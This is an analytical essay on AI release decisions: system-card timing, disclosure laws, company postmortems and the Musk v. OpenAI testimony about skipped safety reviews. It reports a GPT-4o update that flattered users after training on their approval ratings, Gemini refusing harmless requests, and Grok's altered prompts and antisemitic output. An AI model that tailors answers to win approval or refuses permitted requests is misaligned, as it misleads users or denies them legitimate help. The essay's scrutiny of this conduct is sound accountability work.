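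One company described fairly generous terms for outside evaluators in a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). It said it had given them a helpful-only or base model, and that the longest access it had ever given was more than five weeks. It also said it had released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests. But evaluators could publish only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. These are the company's own answers, and a typical evaluator may have had much less than five weeks.

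### Studies of what companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, has done the most systematic count. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found a published safety result for that specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. Nine of the 31 models had a result at or before launch, and the other 22, about 70%, got one only after launch. SemiAnalysis included every release it could find, whether or not anyone had complained, so its rates avoid the selection problem that makes leaks hard to count.

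The study has limits. Its list has about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor variants that hardly any developer would write a full report on. Companies may also have run tests and kept the results private. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so readers can't tell from its numbers how much better OpenAI or Google does.

Other studies have focused more on what companies report than on when they report it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) concluded that even the leading companies lacked independent oversight and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of AI agents in which only four had their own system card. Leon Staufer, the lead author, argued that safety depends on an agent's planning, tools and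 memory as well as on the underlying model. Brundage made much the same complaint about o3-pro.

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare cards after a week in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models. They found it hard because companies run different tests, or run the same test with different versions or settings. These differences also limit what the lag between a model's release and its card can show, since a company that publishes a thin card on launch day would look better on this measure than one that publishes a thorough card a week later.

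### What the dates can and can't show

When a company publishes a system card after releasing the model, customers, governments and rival researchers have to decide how to treat the model at launch without the report. That is a real disadvantage, and it can be established without knowing anything about the company's internal process. But the delay doesn't prove that the tests were unfinished or that the people who approved the release lacked the results, since writing a public document takes time, and lawyers and outside partners may need to check it.

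A long lag can also include work done after the launch. When OpenAI published the GPT-4o card, 87 days after launch, Zach Stein-Perlman, a blogger who follows AI companies' safety practices, noted that METR and Apollo did the evaluations described in it after the model was deployed. Those results can't have informed the decision to release the model in May. Readers could learn this from the card's contents but not from the length of the lag alone.

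A card published on launch day proves that the company had written a report by then, but the results may have arrived after executives had committed to the date. The report may also be unfinished. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes made after publication. On 9 September OpenAI expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the evaluation. OpenAI deserves credit for listing these changes publicly, but someone who recorded only the publication date would miss that part of the evidence was wrong at launch.

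Readers could answer most of the question with three more dates: when the company froze the model (stopped changing it), when the people deciding received the last important test result, and when they signed off. In an invented example, one company freezes its model on 1 May, gets its last result on 12 May, signs off on 14 May, releases the model on 15 May and publishes its card on 6 June. Another signs off on 8 May, gets its last result on 14 May, and releases the model and card together on 15 May. Only the first company had its last result before it approved the release, even though its card lagged the release by 22 days.

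Companies rarely publish these dates. OpenAI wrote that it did a "final sweep" of tests before launching deep research, but it did not give the date, and it warned that the released model's scores might differ somewhat from those in the card. Evaluators sometimes supply some of the missing dates. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the launch, so OpenAI could have acted on them, though the date its executives approved the release is unknown.

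### Laws on when companies must publish

California's SB 53 has made prompt publication, previously voluntary, a legal requirement. Since January 2026, developers covered by the act must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report, and companies may redact it to protect trade secrets or security. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

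New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's act closely, so its requirements for the day a model launches should be similar.

The EU's code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks by the time they put the model on the market. They can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if they act in good faith and submit an interim report first. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company could therefore comply with the code even if the public has to wait for information about those risks.

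These duties make a same-day card less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the law companies published on launch day in 80% of careful launches and 40% of hurried ones. A same-day card would then double the odds that a launch was careful. If the law raises the two figures to 99% and 97%, the card multiplies the odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. OpenAI's zero lags for GPT-5.4 Thinking and Astra both date from after the California act took effect, so they are weak evidence of how carefully the company decided. A late card is still informative. With the same figures, it would be three times as likely after a hurried launch as after a careful one, both before and after the law.

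Disputes will probably shift to SB 53's definitions. The law doesn't count giving outsiders a model as deployment if the main purpose is for them to help develop or evaluate it. Google's account of its "experimental" release sounds a little like this exception, though the exception would be hard to claim for a model offered free to hundreds of millions of people. A company could also argue that a Pro version is not a new or substantially modified model.

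The California act makes a card's contents more trustworthy, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require a company to publish the dates when it froze the model, received the last result or approved the release. The EU's AI Office might obtain those dates by demanding documents from a developer, but it has no duty to publish them.

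## Company postmortems: the 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy update

System cards list a model's tests but seldom record the argument over whether to release the model. Companies occasionally describe that argument in a postmortem, a published account of what went wrong in a launch or incident. The most revealing example concerns a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered them excessively. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to win people's approval without improving the answers.

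OpenAI explained the update twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of 29 April, it wrote that it had tried to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The post mentioned no doubts among testers, so readers could reasonably have concluded that nobody had noticed the problem before launch. OpenAI corrected that impression three days later in a much longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

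### From training to rollback

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them into a single candidate. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy, safety and how much users like them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model's behaviour depends heavily on how much weight engineers give each signal.

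The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards agreement. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in what it called an early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

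The company described four kinds of check on a candidate:

- Offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally gave good results.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that people liked it.
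- In spot checks, experienced staff talked to the model at length, and some of them said it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's deployment process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines for model behavior already discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

The company then had to decide whether some testers' bad feeling about the update was enough reason to hold it back despite its good scores. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

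The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### How OpenAI weighed the evidence

OpenAI's postmortem is rare evidence about a release decision. In it, the company described the test results and the testers' opinions, said which it had trusted, and admitted that it had chosen wrongly. When reporters asked about the original GPT-4o launch in 2024, OpenAI conceded only that the schedule had been tight. The 2025 admission is credible because it made the company look worse than its earlier post had, although OpenAI may have expected staff to tell reporters about the testers' warning anyway.

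Outsiders can also see from the longer post why the A/B test was a poor reason to overrule the testers. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also one of the things the A/B test measured, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound update wins such a test 80% of the time and a flattering one 90%. A win would then multiply the odds that the update was flattering by 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.1. The good result was therefore no reason to dismiss the testers' doubts, and was even very slight evidence in their favour.

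OpenAI regretted the update within three days, but it doesn't seem to have broken any of its written rules by releasing it. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harms such as biological weapons, not flattery. OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it tracked. It weighed testers' doubts about a launch but did not treat them as a veto.

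### The New York Times's reconstruction

In November 2025 The New York Times published a longer history of the same events, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which the Khaleej Times reprinted. The article drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

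| Question | OpenAI's longer post | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did OpenAI launch? | A candidate it doesn't name | "HH", which did best in A/B tests of a handful of versions |
| Who objected? | "Some expert testers" | Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone |
| What was the objection? | It "felt" slightly off; some testers were concerned about tone and style | It was too eager to validate users and keep them talking |
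| What counted in its favour? | Good offline scores, and users liked it | Users preferred it and were more likely to return each day |
| Who decided? | "We" | No named person |
| What replaced it? | An earlier version with "more balanced responses" | "GG", a version from late March that was also sycophantic |

The accounts differ most over the testers' warning. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if staff used the word in the channel but not in their formal comments, or if they created the channel after the testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before they describe the release decision, but they don't date it. If the channel did come before the decision, some staff had identified the fault before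 launch, and OpenAI's wording understates what they knew.

The messages in the channel could settle this. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on several subjects, including sycophancy, but they may never publish what they receive.

OpenAI's post is also vague about engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. The company listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but it didn't report them for this update. Four employees said that users of HH were more likely to come back daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had begun tracking such figures in early 2023 and that this had been controversial inside the company. By April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure of success. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said OpenAI looks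 at it because people return to a useful product. The return figures probably helped HH, but neither account shows how much they influenced the decision.

The two accounts also don't identify who made the decision. Turley was overseeing the update, and Altman announced it on X and praised its improved personality, but somebody else may have approved it. Neither account shows whether Altman or Turley had heard the testers' doubts.

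Only the Times reports that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange e-mails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and that Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Kwon confirmed on the record that the e-mails had alerted the company to a new kind of behaviour. OpenAI's leaders therefore had some warning a month before they released HH, though not about HH itself.

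OpenAI's longer post describes the rollback almost hour by hour but leaves out that the replacement, GG, had a form of the same fault. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG anyway because going back to an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Choosing GG was also a release decision, and it affected hundreds of millions of people.

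The reporters could read both of OpenAI's posts before writing, and OpenAI had authorised some of their interviews, so their agreement with OpenAI on the outline of events adds little evidence. The details about HH, the return figures and the Slack channel are more valuable because OpenAI hadn't published them.

### Google, xAI and Anthropic

Google's February 2024 postmortem contains much less about the decision to launch. Its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate and sometimes offensive pictures of people, and Google paused that feature about three weeks after introducing it. Raghavan (2024) gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become far more cautious than Google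 intended and refused some harmless requests.

Raghavan, a senior vice president, signed the post but didn't say who had tested or approved the feature. He promised "extensive testing" before Google turned it back on, which leaves open whether the company had tested too little before the launch or had tested plenty and missed the problem.

xAI has blamed both an employee and its software for failures of Grok, its chatbot. In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quoted Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, who blamed an unnamed employee for making the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture,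 and that Musk had not been involved.

Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", since users could read the prompt and xAI had quickly reversed the change. But if his account is right, one employee could change Grok's public answers without anyone's approval, which is a more serious finding about sign-off at xAI than where the employee used to work.

In May 2025 Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

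Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in July, and this time xAI blamed code. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update on 7 July had brought back "deprecated" (outdated) instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said that it normally tests changes to Grok before releasing them, but did not say whether it had tested this one. It also did not explain how the instructions originated, though somebody at xAI must have written them.

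Anthropic's postmortem of April 2026 has lower stakes, but it shows how bad changes can get through a fairly careful review. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had got worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting too long. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits.
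- On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep forgetting its earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, after weeks of testing had found no harm. One test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic's 4 March change most resembles OpenAI's decision about HH. Anthropic had evidence on both sides, made a deliberate choice, and later called it "the wrong tradeoff". It reversed the change after 34 days. Anthropic also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which is hard to reconcile with a change it expected to lower intelligence slightly. Its best defence is that it changed only a default setting, told users about it, and let them switch back.

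### What self-investigation leaves out

A company that investigates itself can examine its own training records, test results and staff messages, and can question the people who took part. Its postmortem is probably most reliable on technical causes, because engineers need to find the right cause to fix the problem, and outsiders can often check whether the fix works.

The postmortems are less reliable about who was responsible. None of these companies identified who approved the change that failed. Engineering teams often leave out names so that staff will report mistakes without fear, which is sensible, but the practice protects executives as well as engineers. Babuschkin singled out an employee without naming them, and the only person he named was Musk, whom he cleared.

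The threat of lawsuits also affects what companies are willing to write. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) uses a sentence from OpenAI's 29 April post as an admission to support its claim that the company designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement. Lawyers presumably read such posts before publication for this reason. Admitting a mistake of judgement is less risky for OpenAI than admitting that it knew about a danger. If staff had identified sycophancy by name before the launch, plaintiffs could argue that the company knew. OpenAI therefore has a motive to describe the testers' warning mildly, though this isn't evidence that it did so.

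Companies also choose which failures to explain. In all these cases, users complained publicly before the company published anything. OpenAI's two posts cover the April update, which its most vocal users hated immediately. GG had a version of the same fault, but neither post explains how OpenAI tested or approved it in March. A reader who relied on the postmortems would think only one sycophantic update reached the public, but Altman counted at least two.

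### Promised reforms and later launches

xAI's reforms had the quickest test. According to Newsday, the company promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. The July failure came less than two months later. Members of Congress asked in Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) which of the promised checks xAI had put in place.

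The checks may have existed in July and still failed to stop the harmful instructions, because those arrived through a code update rather than an ordinary prompt edit. Publishing the prompt didn't prevent the failure either. The July update restored an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", which Newsday had already found in the prompt xAI published in May. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported that xAI changed the prompt again a week after the July failure, because its new model, Grok 4, had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

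Anthropic had also made promises after an earlier failure. In September 2025, its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) blamed three infrastructure bugs for weeks of poor answers and admitted that the company's evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality tests on its live systems. In spring 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce users' complaints. The 2025 bugs were in the systems that run its models, but the 2026 problems were in Claude Code, so Anthropic may have kept its promises and, like xAI, prepared for a repeat of the earlier failure rather than for the one that followed.

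OpenAI promised to formally require explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch, and to block a launch over problems such as deception or personality "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks, and explain an update's known limitations in its release notes. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model early.

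Later models seem to have been less sycophantic. In August 2025, as the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had made significant progress on sycophancy compared with GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had an obvious reason to say so then, but outsiders also found improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o until 2026, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

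A better model is only indirect evidence of a better approval process, and OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. Four employees said that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Turley wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. An update that testers disliked and users loved would have been as tempting to release that autumn as HH was in April. The best evidence that OpenAI had kept its promise would be a case where it held back such an update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe none in the seven months after the rollback, though OpenAI would have had little reason to announce one.

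## Litigation discovery: what Musk v. OpenAI showed about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo

Companies decide what goes into a postmortem, but in a lawsuit they have to hand over documents they would rather keep private. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left its board, sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The claims were about charity law, but Musk's lawyers also wanted to show that Altman could not be trusted, partly by citing how OpenAI and Microsoft had handled GPT-4 and related models in 2022 and 2023.

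### How discovery produces evidence

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for an injunction against OpenAI but offered him an early trial on the charity claim. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) explained that the offer gave him a chance to get OpenAI's internal documents and question its people under oath.

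Discovery usually starts with written requests in which each side describes the documents it wants. The other side searches its files and hands over what matches, except privileged material such as legal advice. Lawyers then question witnesses in depositions and show them some of the documents as exhibits. A protective order limits who may see sensitive material, so much of what the two sides exchange stays private unless someone files it publicly or uses it at trial.

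Ilya Sutskever's deposition shows that important documents can stay private, for example when lawyers disagree about whether they were requested. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. On 1 October 2025 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that Sutskever had written for other directors. Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak, but it survived and became Exhibit 19. According to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy posted online, Sutskever had also written a memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers did not have. Sutskever's lawyer said they had never requested it. Molo disagreed and said he would take the matter to the court.

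Sutskever's lawyer also limited the questioning to seven hours and told him not to say what his OpenAI shares were worth. At the end, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, objected that Musk's team had highlighted passages in the exhibits it showed Sutskever, and Molo agreed that the highlighting was not in the originals. Lawyers also choose which pages of a transcript to file, and the published copy of Sutskever's skips from page 169 to page 300.

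A deposition still has a big advantage over a newspaper interview, because the other side also gets to ask questions. Eddy used her turn to ask Sutskever whether a *Wall Street Journal* article on Altman's dismissal was accurate. Its author, Keach Hagey, was writing a book on Altman. Sutskever confirmed Hagey's report that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman. But Hagey had also written that he expected employees to cheer the dismissal, and he said he had expected no strong feelings either way. Sutskever never spoke to Hagey for the article, so she probably got the claim about cheering from someone who was guessing what he thought.

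### The directors' statement and the WilmerHale review

Two boards come up in this dispute. OpenAI's board of directors governed the company and could dismiss its chief executive. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, was supposed to review models before either company deployed them.

When the directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, they said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a release decision had contributed to the dismissal. After Altman returned, the new directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a short summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted because trust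 had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's conclusion was about the directors' motives and did not clear OpenAI's release process. A director could lose trust in Altman because of what he had said about a safety review, without thinking the model was dangerous. The published summary did not cover any particular launch, and OpenAI kept the interviews and documents private. Sutskever testified that the investigators had interviewed him and that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. However, he said he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

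More details of four episodes have since become public. Each involves either what Altman allegedly told or did not tell colleagues about a release, or a release that went ahead before the DSB reviewed it.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no warning and learned of the launch from Twitter. Altman replied that he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Taylor, by then OpenAI's chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject and pointed to the WilmerHale review.

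Jurors watched parts of a video deposition by Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. McCauley and Toner were both directors at the time, so each knew firsthand whether anyone had told her. Their agreement is good evidence that at least some of the outside directors were not told in advance.

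The complaint that "the board" learned of the launch from Twitter makes sense only for the directors who did not work at OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and they already knew about it.

It's also unclear that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI didn't publish a safety framework until more than a year after the launch. It called ChatGPT a research preview, and developers could already use closely related models, so Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention. Almost nobody predicted how popular ChatGPT would become, but that is also why directors might want notice of launches that seem minor. The outside directors had the formal authority to stop the launch but couldn't have used it because they didn't know about the launch beforehand.

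McCauley described this as a general problem. She said the directors' job was to oversee the for-profit company beneath them, but they did not trust the information they were getting. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

### The assurance about GPT-4's features

The second episode, which Hagey described in her book, took place in December 2022, when OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a published excerpt, Altman told the directors that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

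*The New Yorker* returned to the episode in April 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* based its account on a thread by Ronan Farrow, one of the two reporters on the magazine's story. Farrow wrote that Toner had asked for documentation and found that "the most controversial features" had not in fact been approved.

The two versions are compatible, since the two enhancements that lacked approval could also have been the most controversial. But both probably come from Toner, who asked for the documents. She testified at the trial, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers cited her testimony when they attacked Altman's credibility. Repeating an account under oath makes it more reliable but doesn't add a second source.

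This claim is easier to check than most, because it can be compared with the DSB's records of which features it had approved by the date of the meeting. Those records would not show what Altman told the directors, which would require minutes or the memories of others in the room. They also wouldn't show why he said it. He might have known that approval was missing, or someone might have wrongly told him that the DSB had finished.

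Hagey and Farrow also described what Altman told directors about features in a forthcoming model. In the summaries of their accounts, neither claims that OpenAI released those features to the public without approval. If the story is right, the directors had a false impression of the review until Toner asked for the paperwork. Most outside directors probably don't ask for paperwork every time a chief executive says a review went well.

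### GPT-4 in India

Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had reviewed it. *The New York Times* reported this in June 2024, citing Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model, but reportedly acknowledged later that small tests had included an early version of GPT-4. Toner told the Senate about the episode that September. The summary of Hagey's excerpt lists Altman's failure to tell the directors about the test as a separate complaint.

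Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about the release in court on 7 May 2026. She had been on a team that prepared for the risks of highly capable AI and left after OpenAI disbanded it. According to TechCrunch, she said the model was released before the DSB had evaluated it. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people follow reliably.

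Campbell's view of the risk is credible because she was called by Musk's side, and calling the release dangerous would have helped him more. Her view also fits Microsoft and OpenAI's wide release of GPT-4 a few months later. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

Of the four episodes, this one has the best-supported central fact, because it no longer depends on one former director's account. But Campbell, Kokotajlo and Toner may have learned of the test from the same colleagues, and none of them is known to have sat on the DSB or run the test. Microsoft's reported acknowledgement therefore adds more support than a fourth former insider's account would.

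The episode is less clear as evidence about Altman. Microsoft gave users access to the model, and the immediate failure was that a joint review body did not stop it. Altman's responsibility depends on when he found out and what he did then. If he knew beforehand, he let Microsoft bypass a review that OpenAI had helped to set up. If he found out afterwards, the directors' complaint is only that he didn't tell them.

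### GPT-4 Turbo

The fourth episode became the most prominent at trial. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents, on 6 November 2023. The directors dismissed Altman eleven days later.

The accusation first appears in Sutskever's memo from that autumn. He wrote on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", and he titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Mira was Murati, then chief technology officer, and Jason was Kwon. The memo drew new attention in April 2026, when the New Yorker reported on memos by Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other staff, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever had already answered questions about his memo under oath.

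His answers made the memo look weaker. Questioned by Eddy, he agreed that every screenshot in the section had come from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. In 2023 he had thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but in hindsight he realised that he had known it only secondhand. Asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

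Other parts of the memo had the same weakness. Sutskever wrote in it that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who cited a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never checked it with Lightcap. He had suggested several people the directors might want to interview, but he didn't know whether they had interviewed them. He testified that the directors rushed the process because they lacked experience in board matters.

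In *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Peters (2026) reported on Murati's video deposition, which jurors watched on 6 May 2026. Murati testified that Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No." She had checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". As a precaution, she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model.

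Peters did not name the model. The evidence that it was GPT-4 Turbo comes from Sutskever's deposition, where Eddy called the dispute over Kwon's opinion "the Turbo matter" and then asked about GPT-4 Turbo by name. Sutskever accepted the description. The two witnesses were very probably talking about the same model, since both described a dispute over what Kwon thought about the DSB.

Molo gave a third version the day after jurors saw Murati's deposition, while questioning David Schizer. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo's premise was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe.

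| Speaker | Was Altman's statement true? | Did the DSB review the model? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, under oath | He believed in 2023 that it was false | He doesn't know | Murati and her screenshots |
| Murati, under oath | No, as she understood it | Yes, she made sure of it | Her own conversations with Altman and Kwon |
| Molo, questioning an expert | No | No | An assumption he hoped to prove |

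Molo's premise conflicts with Murati's testimony unless the DSB reviewed the model only after its release, and nothing in her reported answers suggests that it did. Murati is the better source because she was at OpenAI at the time. Molo was stating facts for an expert witness, Schizer, to assume, and Schizer's job was not to check them. A reader who saw only Schizer's answer could easily conclude that an expert had found that OpenAI skipped a review.

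Murati's testimony doesn't establish whether Altman lied or was mistaken. Her reported answers show that his account differed from Kwon's, but Altman could have misunderstood Kwon or relied on someone else. Eddy asked Sutskever at his deposition whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever couldn't remember Kwon's title. If another lawyer ran the legal department by then, Altman might have been accurately reporting that person's opinion. Kwon could say what he told Altman, and the department's e-mails might answer the remaining questions, but OpenAI may be entitled to withhold them as legal advice.

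Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor, so she has something to gain if people distrust OpenAI. But Sutskever's memo shows that she made the same accusation in 2023, when she still worked for Altman, and supplied screenshots with it, so she didn't invent the story for the lawsuit or her new company. She also criticised the directors' decision to dismiss Altman, saying it had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone who simply wanted to hurt him would probably not have said so. Neither the memo nor Futurism's *Under Oath*, which covered the same testimony, adds a second witness.

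If Murati is right, Altman told her that a model could skip its safety review, and the formal process worked only because she checked with Kwon instead of taking Altman's word for it. The accounts of GPT-4o suggest that safety staff also relied on Murati when they wanted to delay launches. Altman and Kwon's different answers show that executives could disagree about whether the DSB had to review an updated version of a model. A clear written rule would have made that harder.

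### What Altman answered

Axios reported that when Altman testified in May 2026, he accused Musk of wanting both to profit from OpenAI and to control it, and said Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Altman also testified that Musk had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. This testimony is relevant to Musk's motives for suing, but not to what Kwon said about GPT-4 Turbo or what the DSB had approved in December 2022.

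Altman has also declined to explain why the directors lost trust in him. When The Verge asked, he said, "That will be a better question for them," according to Peters. That is a reasonable answer about other people's motives, but questions about his own conduct would be more useful, such as who told him that the model didn't need a review, and when.

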